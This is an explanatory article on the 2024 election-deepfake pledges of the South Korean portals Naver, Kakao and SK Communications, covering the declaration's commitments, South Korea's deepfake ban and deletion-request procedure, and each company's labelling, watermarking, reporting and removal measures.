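# The election deepfake pledges of Naver, Kakao and SK Communications in South Korea, 2024

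## The 2024 election and the companies' joint declaration

On 8 March 2024, thirty-three days before South Korea's National Assembly election, Naver, Kakao and SK Communications adopted a joint declaration against the malicious use of deepfakes in elections. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that it is hard to tell from a real recording. Each company ran a Korean portal, a website that combines search, news, blogs and discussion boards, and each also announced its own measures. The declaration was voluntary, but a new criminal ban on deepfakes in election campaigns had already been in force since 29 January.

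South Korea elected its single-chamber parliament, the 22nd National Assembly, on 10 April 2024. Official campaigning began on 28 March. According to DW, the National Police Agency warned shortly before then that it was stepping up its monitoring for unfair conduct.

Korean politicians and voters were already familiar with deepfake technology. In the 2022 presidential race, candidates Yoon Suk Yeol and Lee Jae-myung both used AI avatars of themselves to present their pledges to young voters, according to The Korea Times' *April 10 elections under threat from AI deepfake manipulation*. During the local elections that spring, however, a manipulated clip on social media showed Yoon, by then president, endorsing a candidate for head of Namhae County, and viewers wrongly concluded that he had abandoned his political neutrality. A later deepfake on YouTube showed Han Dong-hoon, interim leader of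 the ruling People Power Party, likening liberals to gangsters at a press conference.

The specialists The Korea Times interviewed worried about how quickly fakes could be made and spread. Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs a Seoul non-profit on AI ethics, described a defamatory video that is posted the day before the vote and gets millions of views before the press or the government can check it. In that scenario, a platform that took three days to remove the video would do so after the election. Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security, pointed out that a political YouTuber or blogger could easily make a fake image on a mobile app in about ten minutes.

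### The portals and the bodies around them

Portals matter for political news in South Korea because many people read the news there instead of on publishers' own sites. A newspaper's article appears on the portal's pages, under the portal's name and next to its search box. Maeil Business Newspaper's report on the Munich accord, discussed below, is one of many that can be read in full on Daum. The same companies also host users' posts, so one firm may distribute both a newspaper's report on a candidate and a stranger's video of that candidate.

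Naver's services included search, news, blogs and the discussion groups it calls cafes. Kakao ran the portal Daum, the messaging app KakaoTalk and an image generator named Karlo. SK Communications ran Nate, which had an AI chat service that could also produce images. A user could therefore make an image with Kakao's or SK Communications' tools and post it on one of the same company's sites. In July 2026, Edaily listed Naver, Kakao and Nate among the services averaging a million or more users a day.

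Moderators cannot see everything on these services. In 2026 KISO, an industry body described below, drew up guidelines on false information that apply to portals and KakaoTalk's open chat rooms but exclude private messages and email, Kim reported in *Excluding Private KakaoTalk and Email Messages, Only ‘Publicly Available Information’*. Published accounts of the 2024 declaration do not make this distinction, but it would be unreasonable to fault Kakao for a deepfake that one friend sent another on KakaoTalk.

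The National Election Commission (NEC) is the constitutional body that runs South Korean elections and polices election law. It traces the supervision of online election news, which predates deepfakes, to a March 2004 revision of the Public Official Election Act that set up a separate commission to deal with distorted coverage. In 2024, NEC staff also searched the web themselves for posts that broke the law.

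The Korea Internet Corporations Association (K-Internet), the industry's trade association, announced the joint declaration. Four of the eleven vice-chair companies that voted on its board in December 2023 were foreign: Google Korea, Meta Korea, Netflix and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Google had just returned, ten years after it gave up its seat amid conflicts with local firms, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google Korea Returns as Vice Chairman Member of Korea Internet Corporations Association*.

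Portal companies founded KISO, the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization, in 2009. A white paper (KISO, 2024) listed sixteen member companies, starting with Naver, Kakao and SK Communications. KISO writes common rules on what content to leave up or take down, and its members agree to follow them. It has no public authority. Its press release *딥페이크 선거 영상, 조금이라도 오인 가능성 있다면 법 위반* (2025) illustrates how it works with the NEC. Before the 2025 presidential election, KISO brought NEC officials together with staff from Naver, Kakao, Nate and other services. The officials explained the election law and asked KISO's members to cooperate actively with deletion requests, which are the NEC's formal demands that a platform remove an unlawful post.

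KISO, which did not write the joint declaration, took up the same subject a week later. In a release of 15 March, KISO (2024) announced that its New Technology Committee, a panel of academics in which Naver, Kakao and several chatbot firms take part, had begun to discuss deepfakes. The committee planned to collect and analyse cases, then survey users, and then decide on suitable countermeasures. This was a slow plan with the vote only twenty-six days away. KISO also planned to cooperate with the NEC and to act quickly on deepfake disinformation once it was clearly confirmed. Waiting for confirmation protects lawful posts but delays action.

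### Six companies in February, three in March

The declaration grew out of a larger group. On 26 February, Google Korea, Meta, TikTok, Naver, Kakao, SK Communications and other K-Internet members announced that they would form a voluntary consultative body for the April election and that year's by-elections. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Big Tech Companies Including Nekao Form Voluntary Council to Counter Election Deepfakes* ("Nekao" is shorthand for Naver and Kakao), the agreement they were still working out was to cover work to reduce the risks, talks between companies to stop malicious deepfakes from spreading, and continuing discussion with outside experts. The companies promised details as soon as possible.

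The details came eleven days later, without half of the companies named earlier. The Asia Business Daily's *Nakao Adopts Joint Declaration to Prevent Malicious Election Deepfakes* listed only Naver, Kakao and SK Communications as adopters. K-Internet presented the declaration as part of the consultative body's work.

K-Internet explained the difference on 8 March by pointing out that big tech companies had already announced their policies through the Munich accord. A group of technology companies had announced this accord on deceptive AI in the elections of 2024 at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February. Google, Meta and TikTok all signed it, as Bond (2024) reported in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*. K-Internet's next sentence is muddled in the English version that The Asia Business Daily published, which says that "we" will take part in the consultative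 body together with the domestic companies, in line with the accord. This most likely means that the foreign firms would stay in the consultative body on the basis of the accord, while the Korean firms, which had not signed it, needed a text of their own.

LG AI Research's *AI Elections Accord* describes the laboratory as the only Korean firm among the twenty companies that launched the accord. Maeil Business Newspaper's *LG joins global front countering deepfake content* (2024) reported in mid-March that it was still the only Korean signatory, out of twenty-three by then. LG AI Research develops AI models and runs no portal, so its signature did not commit any of the sites where Korean voters read and posted about the election.

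| Company | Named in the consultative body, 26 February | Named as adopting the joint declaration, 8 March | Signed the Munich accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kakao | Yes | Yes | No |
| SK Communications | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes (Google Korea) | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| TikTok | Yes | No | Yes |
| LG AI Research | No | No | Yes |

The fake of Han Dong-hoon appeared on YouTube, which belongs to Google, so it fell under the Munich accord. The joint declaration would have applied only if someone had copied the clip to a portal. The three Korean companies could therefore have kept every promise they made while the best-known fakes of the campaign circulated on other sites.

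Maeil Business Newspaper instead described the declaration as a response to the revised election law. Both accounts can be true, since the ban had been in force for thirty-nine days and the accord was three weeks old when the companies adopted the declaration. However, the declaration's contents show that its form draws more on the Munich accord than on the law.

### What the companies committed themselves to

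In their February announcement, the companies defined a "malicious election deepfake" as deepfake video, audio or imagery maliciously created or edited to influence an election. They wrote this definition for the agreement they were then preparing. The reports of 8 March use the same term without redefining it, so the February definition is the best guide to what the declaration covers.

The word "malicious" makes the Korean definition depend on motive, which a moderator can rarely see. A video of a candidate confessing to a crime could come from a rival's campaign, a satirist or a bored teenager, and the file would look the same in each case. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) instead targets convincing AI-made content that deceptively fakes the appearance, words or actions of candidates, election officials and other key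 figures, or that gives voters false information about when, where and how to vote. A moderator can check most of that by examining the content. The Korean definition is wider in one respect, since it is not limited to particular people or to facts about voting. But a company could leave a post up and argue that it was not malicious, so the declaration did not apply.

The companies made four main commitments. The first was to detect malicious election deepfakes and act on them promptly. It is the most important of the four and most needs numbers, because "promptly" could mean an hour or a week. The commitment, as reported, also does not specify how detection should work. A company could scan every upload with software, employ people to look, or wait for users to complain. All three count as detection under the Munich accord, but they differ enormously in what they would catch on the eve of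 a vote.

Second, the companies would disclose their response policies. A single web page stating what a company intends to do would satisfy this commitment. It did not require them to disclose results, such as how many posts they found, how many they removed and how long that took. The Munich signatories' commitment was hardly stricter. They promised transparency about how they deal with such content, and listed publishing their policies as one way to provide it.

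The third commitment was to step up exchanges between the companies to stop deepfakes from spreading. A video that Naver deletes from a cafe can be on a Daum board a minute later, and Kakao's staff have to find it themselves unless Naver has told them about it. The Munich text gives best practices, tools, and technical signals about a particular piece of content as examples of what companies might share. The Korean reports mention no channel, contact points or shared database. This is the hardest promise to verify from outside, because communication between moderation teams is not public.

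The last commitment was to raise public awareness. Warning notices and banners are cheap, quick to put up and visible to anyone who visits the site, so a company can easily show that it kept this promise. It is much harder to establish whether the notices changed what anyone believed. Still, the commitment was not trivial. Jeon told The Korea Times that public awareness that any image might be fabricated mattered more than the laws.

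These four commitments correspond to five of the Munich accord's eight steps, because the accord treats detection and response separately. They don't cover the other three steps: developing technology that marks or traces AI-made content, assessing a company's own AI models for the risk of abuse, and continuing to engage with academics and civil society. The February plan had included talks with outside experts, but the commitments reported in March did not. The joint text dealt mostly with deepfakes already online and left measures concerning how they are made to each company. Naver was researching ways to verify where content comes from, Kakao was preparing an invisible watermark for Karlo's images, and SK Communications restricted politicians' names in its image tool.

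The declaration was meant to provide a framework for cooperation during the election period. The Asia Business Daily mentions no deadline, measurable target, reporting duty or penalty. Its short article may have left out some terms, but a reporter would probably have mentioned a fine or a 24-hour limit. The Munich accord is no stricter. Its signatories called it a voluntary framework, committed to its steps "through 2024", and described those steps with verbs such as "seeking" and "supporting". Maeil Business Newspaper noted complaints that the accord could not be enforced.

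Nobody can therefore formally find the companies in breach of the declaration. A reader can still check whether each promise, joint or individual, was specific enough for an outsider to verify, whether the company put it in place before 10 April, and whether the company or anyone else published results. SK Communications' restriction on politicians' names was easy to verify, since anyone with access to the tool could type in a name. Naver's research into tracing content was never meant to be in place by the election, because the company described it as a medium- to long-term goal. The removal of posts is harder to assess, because the deepfake ban and the NEC's deletion requests could also have led to removals. If a portal took down a video because the NEC had demanded it, the removal is evidence that the company complied with the law, but little evidence of whether it would have kept its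 word without the demand.

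## The deepfake ban and how a post is ordered down

By the time of the joint declaration, the law already banned campaign deepfakes and required portals to remove unlawful posts when an election commission demanded it. It did not require portals to look for such posts. The declaration could therefore add to the law by getting the companies to act before a demand arrived, or to act on posts that the ban did not cover.

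### From campaign novelty to crime

In the 2022 presidential race, Yoon's avatar gave cheeky answers to the public's questions in a video series called "AI Yoon Suk Yeol". Lee Jun-seok, then leader of the People Power Party, introduced the series. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), people saw such videos more as a clever campaign tool than as a problem for regulators. Calls for regulation grew in June 2022, after some of the party's local candidates faked endorsements by Yoon.

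Election law had no rule on deepfakes as such, whether or not they contained a false statement. But Article 250 of the Public Official Election Act already punished false claims about who supports a candidate. Open Net (2025), a Korean group that campaigns for free speech online, points out that the NEC had said it could use this offence against deepfakes that present false facts. The newspaper is therefore only partly right in reporting that the NEC could do little because election law had no applicable provision.

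A special committee of the National Assembly took up the matter in November 2023. Its members first leaned towards allowing AI-made content if campaigns labelled it clearly, and they discussed how AI might reduce campaign costs. Jang Dong-hyeok, a committee member who later became leader of the People Power Party, objected that fake videos were difficult to define in law and that the potential for abuse was extensive. His argument helped move the committee towards a blanket ban in the 90 days before a vote. Such a ban covers true content too, so it can be applied without deciding what is fake. But it still requires a distinction between realistic and unrealistic material, which the NEC later drew very strictly.

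Lawmakers looked at a California law that restricts election deepfakes for 60 days before a vote. The Korean ban's 90-day period matched an existing rule, Article 111 of the Act, which stops legislators from publishing reports on their own parliamentary work shortly before an election. Article 111 exempts websites, email and text messages, but the deepfake ban has no such exemption.

The National Assembly passed the amendment on 20 December 2023. The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* gave two incompatible start dates for the ban: one month after promulgation, and 11 January, the ninetieth day before the vote. The Act dates the new article 28 December, and the ban took effect on 29 January. Campaigning with a realistic deepfake therefore did not break the new article during the first eighteen days of the 90-day window, although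 spreading false statements about candidates was illegal throughout.

### What Article 82-8 forbids

From 90 days before an election until election day, nobody may make, edit, distribute, screen or post the banned material, even if they have no link to a candidate. Someone who shares a stranger's clip on a Daum board can therefore commit the offence.

The person must act for the purpose of election campaigning. Article 58 of the Act defines campaigning as an act to get someone elected or to prevent their election, and excludes simple expressions of opinion about an election, ordinary party activity and preparations for standing. The courts judge purpose by outward conduct rather than by what the poster was thinking. A casebook that the NEC published for the 2026 local elections cites a 2016 Supreme Court ruling that the aim of electing or defeating a particular candidate must be objectively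 recognisable from a voter's point of view in the circumstances of the time. A moderator can apply much of this test by reading the post and its caption.

To fall under the ban, material must be a sound, an image, a video or something similar made with "artificial intelligence technology, etc." The "etc." may leave room for other software. The material must also be virtual and hard to distinguish from reality, so the ban does not cover an obvious cartoon of a candidate, even a rude one. The Act does not specify how hard the distinction has to be, or for whom.

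The ban applies even if the content is true, the person depicted does not object, and the poster means no harm. Labelling a deepfake does not exempt it. Article 82-8 requires campaigners to mark deepfakes clearly as AI-made, but only outside the 90 days. This duty had no effect on the April 2024 election, because it was not in force before 29 January and the ban covered the same material from that day.

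Breaking the ban carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. If an employee breaks it in the course of a company's business, Article 260 makes the company liable to the fine as well, unless it took due care to prevent the offence.

### One clip under the law and the declaration

The declaration covers only malicious deepfakes. An invented example shows how far this is from the law.

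Suppose that on 20 March 2024 a supporter posts a clip in a Naver cafe for residents of a district in Busan. The clip shows a candidate promising to bring a children's hospital to the district, but the supporter generated her face and voice with AI. The candidate did make that pledge, and she agreed to the clip. The caption says the video is AI-made and asks people to vote for her.

The clip is illegal under Article 82-8. The appeal for votes makes it campaigning, AI produced it, viewers could easily take it for a real recording, and the supporter posted it twenty-one days before the election. The candidate's consent, the truth of the pledge and the label make no difference. But the clip is not malicious under the declaration, so Naver could leave it up without breaking its promise. Naver would have to delete it only if an election commission demanded it.

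Suppose the clip instead showed an election official announcing that the district's polling stations will close at noon. If the supporter wanted to keep people from voting, the clip is malicious and the declaration covers it. It is less certain that Article 82-8 does, because the courts define campaigning as working for or against a particular candidate, and this clip favours none. Other articles of the Act may well apply. Still, a portal that removed the clip on its own initiative would have gone beyond what the deepfake ban clearly required of anyone.

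Both texts cover many of the fakes that worried people before the election. For example, a faked confession to bribery, posted to ruin a candidate's chances, is malicious and is also illegal campaigning.

### From request to removal

Article 82-4 of the Public Official Election Act sets out the procedure for deletion requests. The procedure is older than the deepfake ban and applies to any online information that violates the Act. It starts when an election commission or a candidate finds such information. The NEC and the regional and local commissions below it may issue a request, except for those at the lowest level, in towns and neighbourhoods. They can ask the person who posted the material or the operator of the site to delete it. For information in transit, they can ask the service provider to stop or restrict carrying it.

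A candidate can also send a request, but the Act does not oblige the operator to comply. If the operator refuses, the candidate can report this in writing to the election commission for the constituency. The commission then decides whether the post breaks the law and, if so, may issue its own request. Before the 2025 presidential election, KISO applied a rule for candidates who asked for a temporary block on an election post. Member companies were to refer them to the NEC and follow its decision.

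Anyone who receives a commission's request must comply "without delay". The Act sets no deadline in hours, so it is no more precise about deletion than the declaration, which promises prompt action. The Act does set such deadlines elsewhere, for example giving an online news outlet 12 hours to publish a reply from a candidate harmed by its distorted coverage.

After removing a post, the operator must tell the poster that a commission requested the removal and that the poster can object. The operator can object within three days of the request, and the poster within three days of the removal. Both objections go to the commission that made the request. Article 82-4 does not suspend the duty to comply while an objection is pending, so an operator that disagrees has good reason to remove the post before objecting.

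The penalties for refusing are much lower than those for posting:

| Conduct | Article | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning with a deepfake within the 90 days | 255(5) | Up to 7 years in prison, or a fine of 10 to 50 million won |
| Failing to label a campaign deepfake outside the 90 days | 261(3) | Administrative fine of up to 10 million won |
| The same, while publishing false facts to help a candidate | 250(4) | Up to 5 years in prison, or a fine of up to 50 million won |
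| The same, while publishing false facts to harm a candidate | 250(4) | Up to 7 years in prison, or a fine of 10 to 50 million won |
| Failing to comply with one deletion request | 261(6) | Administrative fine of up to 3 million won |
| Failing to comply with two or more deletion requests | 256(3) | Up to 2 years in prison, or a fine of up to 4 million won |

These sums are trivial for a company like Naver or Kakao. A stronger reason to comply is that repeated refusal can lead to a criminal case and a prison sentence for an individual.

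The portal did not initiate any of these steps. Articles 82-4 and 82-8 did not require it to search for deepfakes, warn other portals about them, publish a policy or educate its users, all of which the three companies promised to do. A portal had to delete a post when a commission requested it, but could decide for itself whether to delete one earlier or in response to a complaint from an ordinary user or a candidate.

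### How wide is the ban?

The NEC reads the ban broadly. KISO reported that at the April 2025 meeting with the portals, NEC officials said "hard to distinguish from reality" means that voters cannot tell the difference intuitively, with ordinary common sense. They said material breaks the law if there is even a slight chance that voters will take it for real. This goes further than the wording of the Act. A clip that fools one inattentive viewer in a hundred is not hard to distinguish from reality in the usual sense, but it would break the law under the NEC's reading. The officials gave this explanation a year after the 2024 election, so it is not evidence of what the NEC had told the portals before that vote.

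One practical argument for a strict rule is that it is quicker to apply. Two days before an election, an official may not have time to establish whether a candidate agreed to a video or whether a claim in it is true, but can more quickly judge whether it looks real. The official still has to know that AI made the video, which gets harder as fakes improve. An NEC official told Korea JoongAng Daily in 2026 that staff increasingly depended on detection software because they could not easily tell many videos from real footage by eye. The official also said that people often complained about interference with posts they had made simply as fans of a politician.

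Open Net filed a constitutional complaint against Article 82-8 on 1 October 2025. It objects mainly that the ban applies regardless of whether the content is true, whether the person depicted consented and whether the poster labelled it. The ban can therefore cover satire, a reconstruction of a proven event that has no surviving footage, or a campaign picture in which AI has only made the weather look better. It can also apply to a voter who fears reprisals and uses an AI-made face to campaign. Open Net argues that the existing offence of publishing false facts was enough to deal with the harmful cases.

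That last argument has some force. Article 82-4 prohibits spreading false facts about candidates online, so commissions could already demand the deletion of deepfakes that did this before the ban. The ban let them also act against deepfakes containing true statements, opinions, and claims that nobody had yet had time to check. The power to act on unchecked claims is valuable in the last days of a campaign, and Open Net's alternative would remove it. But the need for speed is a weak justification for also making the Busan hospital clip a crime, with a prison term of up to seven years, when a label requirement would have dealt with it.

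The complaint had not overturned the ban by May 2026, when Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the ban was in force for the June local elections. Park Myoung-ho, a political scientist at Dongguk University, told the newspaper that standards would probably become clearer as enforcement cases and court rulings accumulated over several elections.

A court has already ruled on a deletion request, although the case concerned insults based on sex, not deepfakes. On 13 April 2020, two days before that year's National Assembly election, the Daejeon election commission asked the operator of an online community for women to delete three posts. It cited Article 110(2), which forbids campaigning by publicly insulting a sex or a region in connection with a party or candidate. The operator sued to annul the request, and the Daejeon High Court sided with the commission in 2023.

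On 11 December 2025 the Supreme Court overturned that judgment in case 2023Du39601 and sent the case back to the High Court. The Supreme Court held that none of the posts violated Article 110(2). One post counted as campaigning because it urged readers to vote for right-wing parties, but its sex-based insults were not directly about a party or candidate. Another attacked a journalist or news outlet for singling out two women among the many candidates with criminal records. A third condemned a man who had thrown a stone at a party member helping with a woman's campaign. The court found that these last two posts were not campaigning, even though both appeared just before an election and dealt with candidates.

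The deepfake ban also requires a campaign purpose, so the same reasoning could protect an AI-made clip that mocks a newspaper's election coverage. The case confirms that a site operator can challenge a deletion request in court and win. But the Supreme Court ruled five years and eight months after the request, so a portal that doubted a request in March 2024 could not count on an answer from the courts before the vote.

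## What each company did, from making a deepfake to removing it

The law let the companies decide what to do about a deepfake until an election commission demanded its deletion. The best record of what they did is KISO's release of 15 March 2024, which separates measures already running from those still planned. But KISO was not an independent auditor. According to its white paper, the heads of its main member companies, including Naver, Kakao and SK Communications, sat on its board. KISO published the release after a meeting where members described their own work. The release also came out too early to show whether the companies carried out the planned measures.

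### Making

In February 2024, before the declaration, Naver's chatbot Clova X let some users edit images but blocked requests that raised safety issues, such as face synthesis, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Naver goes all-out to detect deepfake search results* (2024). The block would have covered requests to put a candidate's face into a compromising photograph.

The measures Naver added for the election dealt more with wrong AI answers than with deepfakes. On 28 February it announced that it would explain the technical limits of Clova X and Cue, its AI search service, to users who asked for election information or predictions. It would also display a caution at the bottom of the chat window during the election period, as The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Issues Election Warnings for AI Services... Strengthens Deepfake Countermeasures* reported. Such a notice might stop a voter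 from trusting a chatbot's invented account of a candidate's record, but it has no effect on a fake video. KISO's March release does not mention these notices, so it does not confirm that they appeared.

SK Communications restricted the use of major politicians' names in image requests on Nate's AI Chat. A filter of this kind blocks requests that contain a name on a list. This restriction and Naver's block on face synthesis are the only measures in this section that work before an image exists. But users may get around a name filter with a nickname, a misspelling or a description such as "the leader of the ruling party". A list of major politicians would probably also leave out most constituency candidates, who have fewer ways to rebut a fake.

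The block's start date is not quite certain. On 8 March, The Asia Business Daily described it as already working. A week later, KISO said only that the company had prepared a way to prevent election deepfakes by restricting names. Neither source mentions anyone testing the block.

Kakao chose to mark images instead. Its *content guide* for developers who used Karlo prohibited harming others, but a written rule could not stop the tool from producing an image. On 8 March Kakao was still preparing its invisible watermark, a signal that software can detect but people cannot see. By 13 March it had added the watermark to Karlo AI Profile, a KakaoTalk channel, and planned to add it to the web tool Karlo.ai by the end of the month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Introduces Watermark on AI-Generated Images Ahead of General Election*. KISO confirmed two days later that Kakao had added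 the watermark to Karlo, but did not distinguish between the two tools.

Karlo AI Profile was a sensible place to start because it used photographs of real faces. Users uploaded one to ten photographs, chose a theme, paid a launch price of 990 won and received ten portraits within five minutes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Profile Images in an Instant… KakaoTalk Channel 'Kallo AI Profile'*.

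### How an invisible watermark works, and what it misses

The reports do not describe Kakao's method, but a simple scheme illustrates the principle. A secret key randomly divides an image's pixels into two halves. The generator makes each pixel in one half one step brighter and each pixel in the other half one step darker on a 256-step scale, which is too small a change for people to notice.

A program with the key looks for the mark by adding up the brightness of the plus pixels, subtracting that of the minus pixels, and dividing by the total number of pixels. The result is close to 1 in a marked image and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the two halves almost cancel out. Karlo AI Profile's largest images measured 1,024 by 1,536 pixels, or about 1.6 million pixels. If the standard deviation of their brightness is 50 steps, chance typically moves the result by only 50 divided by the square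 root of 1.6 million, or about 0.04, which is far too little to bring an unmarked image's result to 1.

Blurring or heavy compression can erase such a fine pattern, and cropping shifts the pixels out of line with the key. Practical systems therefore use coarser patterns and repeat them across the image. Kakao said its watermark survived editing, but the newspaper reported no test and did not specify which edits.

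Even a watermark that survives every edit would leave many deepfakes unmarked. Karlo's watermark appears only on Karlo's images, so a missing mark does not show that a picture is real. A fake made with one of the mobile apps that Kim Myung-joo warned about would not carry it. Karlo also made still images, while many of the fakes that worried people before the election were videos or cloned voices.

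Viewers cannot see Karlo's watermark, so it helps only if someone runs the detector. Neither KISO nor The Asia Business Daily reported that Kakao scanned uploads to Daum for the watermark or gave the detector to Naver, SK Communications or the NEC. Without such checks, the watermark could help investigators trace an image to Karlo after a complaint, but it would not warn voters who saw the image before then.

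### Publishing

Naver and Kakao both labelled news articles written by software. Naver made the notice in the body of the article more prominent, and Kakao put one at the top. KISO quotes Kakao's label, in translation, as "This article was generated by AI", but The Asia Business Daily had reported two days earlier that the label would describe the article as written by an automatic generation algorithm. Kakao may have changed the text, or the newspaper may have paraphrased it, but both versions give the reader the same information.

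The more serious limitation is that these labels applied to news articles, not to AI-made images, audio or video that users uploaded. They did not cover a fake video that a supporter posted in a Naver cafe or on a Daum board. A label would at least have let viewers know that such a video was AI-made while it remained online.

Naver showed users a message about deepfakes when they posted a video on a blog or in a cafe, and KISO confirmed in March that this was running. Naver said it wanted to prevent people from using deepfakes inadvertently. The message could have made the well-meaning supporter in the Busan example reconsider, but someone who intended to deceive voters could ignore it. People who later watched the video did not see the message. Neither source reports a similar warning at Kakao. SK Communications planned deepfake notices within its services but did not specify where they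 would appear.

Viewers could have learned more from a technical standard for verifying where content comes from. A camera or AI tool attaches a signed record to a file, and a website can read the record and display a label. Naver said in March 2024 that it was promoting the adoption of global standards of this kind, but it is hard to tell what came of this. Before the June 2026 local elections, Digital Today reported that TikTok sometimes labelled AI-made posts itself using one such system, C2PA, but mentioned nothing similar at Naver. The article was mainly about election pages and comments, so this is only weak evidence that Naver had not adopted a standard.

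### Finding

In their joint declaration, the companies promised to detect deepfakes, but none reported using software to find them among users' posts before the election. Naver was still researching detection technology.

Naver showed a notice at the top of its results when someone searched for deepfake-related terms. In February it was still discussing which terms should trigger the notice, and by 15 March KISO described the notice as running. Naver also planned a help section on types of damage and how to report them. The notice and help section would be useful to people who already suspected a fake, but a voter who searched only for a candidate's name might not see the notice, depending on which terms Naver had chosen.

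Naver's most labour-intensive measure was its plan to monitor news comments around the clock with more staff and set up a hotline between departments for urgent cases. The monitoring could catch comments that spread a false story or linked to a fake. But comments are mostly text, so the deepfake itself would more likely be in a blog or cafe post. KISO did not mention the monitoring or the hotline in March 2024. Digital Today reported in 2026 that Naver was using both, but this does not show that they were running in 2024.

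Kakao planned a campaign to alert users to deepfakes through search keywords and banners. KISO said that it and the three portals had added deepfake-related terms to a shared database of harmful search terms, although that database exists to protect minors.

### Reporting

The portals were not using detection software, so they depended heavily on reports from users. Naver added two sections to the main page of its report centre, one for false election information and one for deepfakes. KISO said both were in place. A voter could therefore report a clip directly to the company that hosted it without knowing whether it broke the law.

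Kakao connected people who reported violations to the NEC's reporting centre. This brought in officials who knew the law and could issue a binding request, but it added a step before removal. The process also worked better for illegal posts than for merely malicious ones. For example, the NEC might first have had to establish which article the fake polling-station announcement violated.

Daum also carried other banners, including ones for reporting defamatory posts and misinformation, according to The Asia Business Daily. KISO listed detailed guidance on reporting deepfakes as a future part of Kakao's campaign. SK Communications' channel for reporting false election information was also still a plan on 15 March.

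### Removing

Kakao made the clearest individual promise on removal. It said it would delete deepfake videos, or still images captured from them, or take similar action if they appeared in public areas of its services, but it set no deadline. The promise did not cover private chats, so it did not require Kakao to act if a fake passed from one private KakaoTalk group to another. The report did not define "public areas", so it was unclear in 2024 whether open chat rooms, which strangers can join, counted.

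Neither KISO nor The Asia Business Daily reported a separate promise by Naver or SK Communications to delete deepfakes, only their joint commitment to act promptly.

Article 18 of KISO's policy limited what all three companies would do on their own about complaints from candidates. The same rule sent candidates to the NEC before the 2025 presidential election. It covers requests for temporary blocks and, during the official campaign, candidates' deletion demands under election law. The rule was in force in 2024. KISO had last revised it in April 2022, it expressly covers National Assembly elections, and KISO held a seminar with the NEC in November 2023 to prepare members for the 2024 election.

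The rule covers party nominees, people who have announced they will run, and candidates' spouses, parents, children and siblings, among others. KISO added relatives in 2022 so that voters could find more information about candidates' families, which had become a major factor in how they judged candidates. The reasoning is sound, because politicians have an obvious motive to call an embarrassing but genuine video a deepfake, and a portal that gave in to them would hide information from voters.

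But the rule also slows down complaints from candidates, who are the most likely to know that a clip of them is fake. If a candidate reports a clip in a Naver cafe that falsely shows her confessing to bribery, Naver must refer her to the commission. Yet Article 18 does not stop Naver from deleting the same clip immediately if a neighbour reports it through Naver's own channel.

Under KISO's policy, members normally refuse a candidate's request to remove a suggested search term, but they can make an exception if the term leads to posts clearly proved false. A candidate could use this exception against a suggestion that leads to a debunked deepfake. Since 2018 the policy has also let members delete false posts that imitate a news outlet's articles, except parody and satire, although the election rules take precedence where they apply.

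### The state of the measures before the vote

In the table, "in place" means KISO or a newspaper described the measure as running before the election. "Planned" means the company announced it, but neither KISO nor the newspapers cited here confirmed it before the vote. "No evidence" means these sources do not attribute the measure to the company.

| Step | Measure | Naver | Kakao | SK Communications |
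|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Block on some image requests | In place | No evidence | In place on 8 March; less definite on 15 March |
| Making | Invisible watermark | No evidence | In place in Karlo AI Profile; planned for Karlo.ai | No evidence |
| Making | Election notices in AI chat and search | Planned | No evidence | No evidence |
| Publishing | Labels on AI-written news | In place | In place | No evidence |
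| Publishing | Warning to people posting video | In place | No evidence | No evidence |
| Finding | Deepfake notices for users | In place | Planned | Planned |
| Finding | Round-the-clock comment monitoring | Planned | No evidence | No evidence |
| Finding | Deepfake detection software | Long-term research | No evidence | No evidence |
| Reporting | Route for users' reports | In place | In place, through the NEC | Planned |
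| Removing | Individual promise to delete deepfakes | No evidence | Promised; no evidence of results | No evidence |
| Removing | Referral of candidates to the NEC | In place | In place | In place |

Naver had the most measures in place, but most either informed users or relied on users to act. SK Communications had the fewest, and much of its plan depended on what it did in the weeks left before the vote.

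KISO and the newspapers did not say how many warnings the companies displayed, how many reports they received or how many deepfakes they deleted on their own initiative. TikTok has given some figures on the results of its moderation. In 2026 it told reporters that it had acted proactively on 99% of the content it deleted, and had removed 86% of that before anyone viewed it. These are the company's own figures and cover all kinds of content.

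Most of the 2024 tools can no longer be tested. Kakao announced that it would close Karlo's interface for outside developers on 30 September 2024, though its notice did not mention Karlo AI Profile or Karlo.ai. Naver scheduled the end of Clova X and Cue for 9 April 2026, according to Digital Today. The Korea Times reported in *Naver winds down services to bolster AI, commerce businesses* (2026) that Naver folded them into newer search features. Daum had a new owner, Upstage, by June 2026, according to Park's *AI reshapes Korea's search market as Naver surges and Daum plots comeback* (2026). Nate was still operating in 2026.

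### From voluntary measures to legal duties

In late August 2024, Kim Jang-gyeom of the People Power Party introduced a bill to address the missing labels on users' uploads. It would require large platforms to provide a way to label AI-made content. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Nakao AI Content to Get 'Tags'*, people uploading to Naver's boards or KakaoTalk chats would probably have to tick a box stating whether AI had made the material. Platforms would have to try to delete or block unlabelled AI content, and could be fined if they set up no labelling method. Covering KakaoTalk chats would have taken the plan well beyond Kakao's election promise. Naver, Kakao and four foreign platforms discussed the plan with the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator behind it, and the industry asked for more time.

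This plan does not seem to have changed what the portals did by the June 2026 elections. Digital Today reported that TikTok required creators to label realistic AI-made content, but did not describe any upload question at Naver or Daum. By then, a different labelling duty had come into force under the AI Basic Act. It applies to businesses that offer AI products, not to ordinary people who post what those products make, so it covers making a deepfake more than publishing one.

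Invisible watermarks remained partly voluntary. In May 2026 Kakao (2026) announced that it would start adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to images and videos from its Kanana models in the second half of the year. Its short AI-made videos already carried a visible Kanana logo. Kakao presented the invisible watermark as going beyond its legal obligations and said that a video could still be identified as AI-made after editing. Adding the watermark to videos addresses one gap in the Karlo watermark, but videos made with other companies' tools that add no watermark remain a problem.

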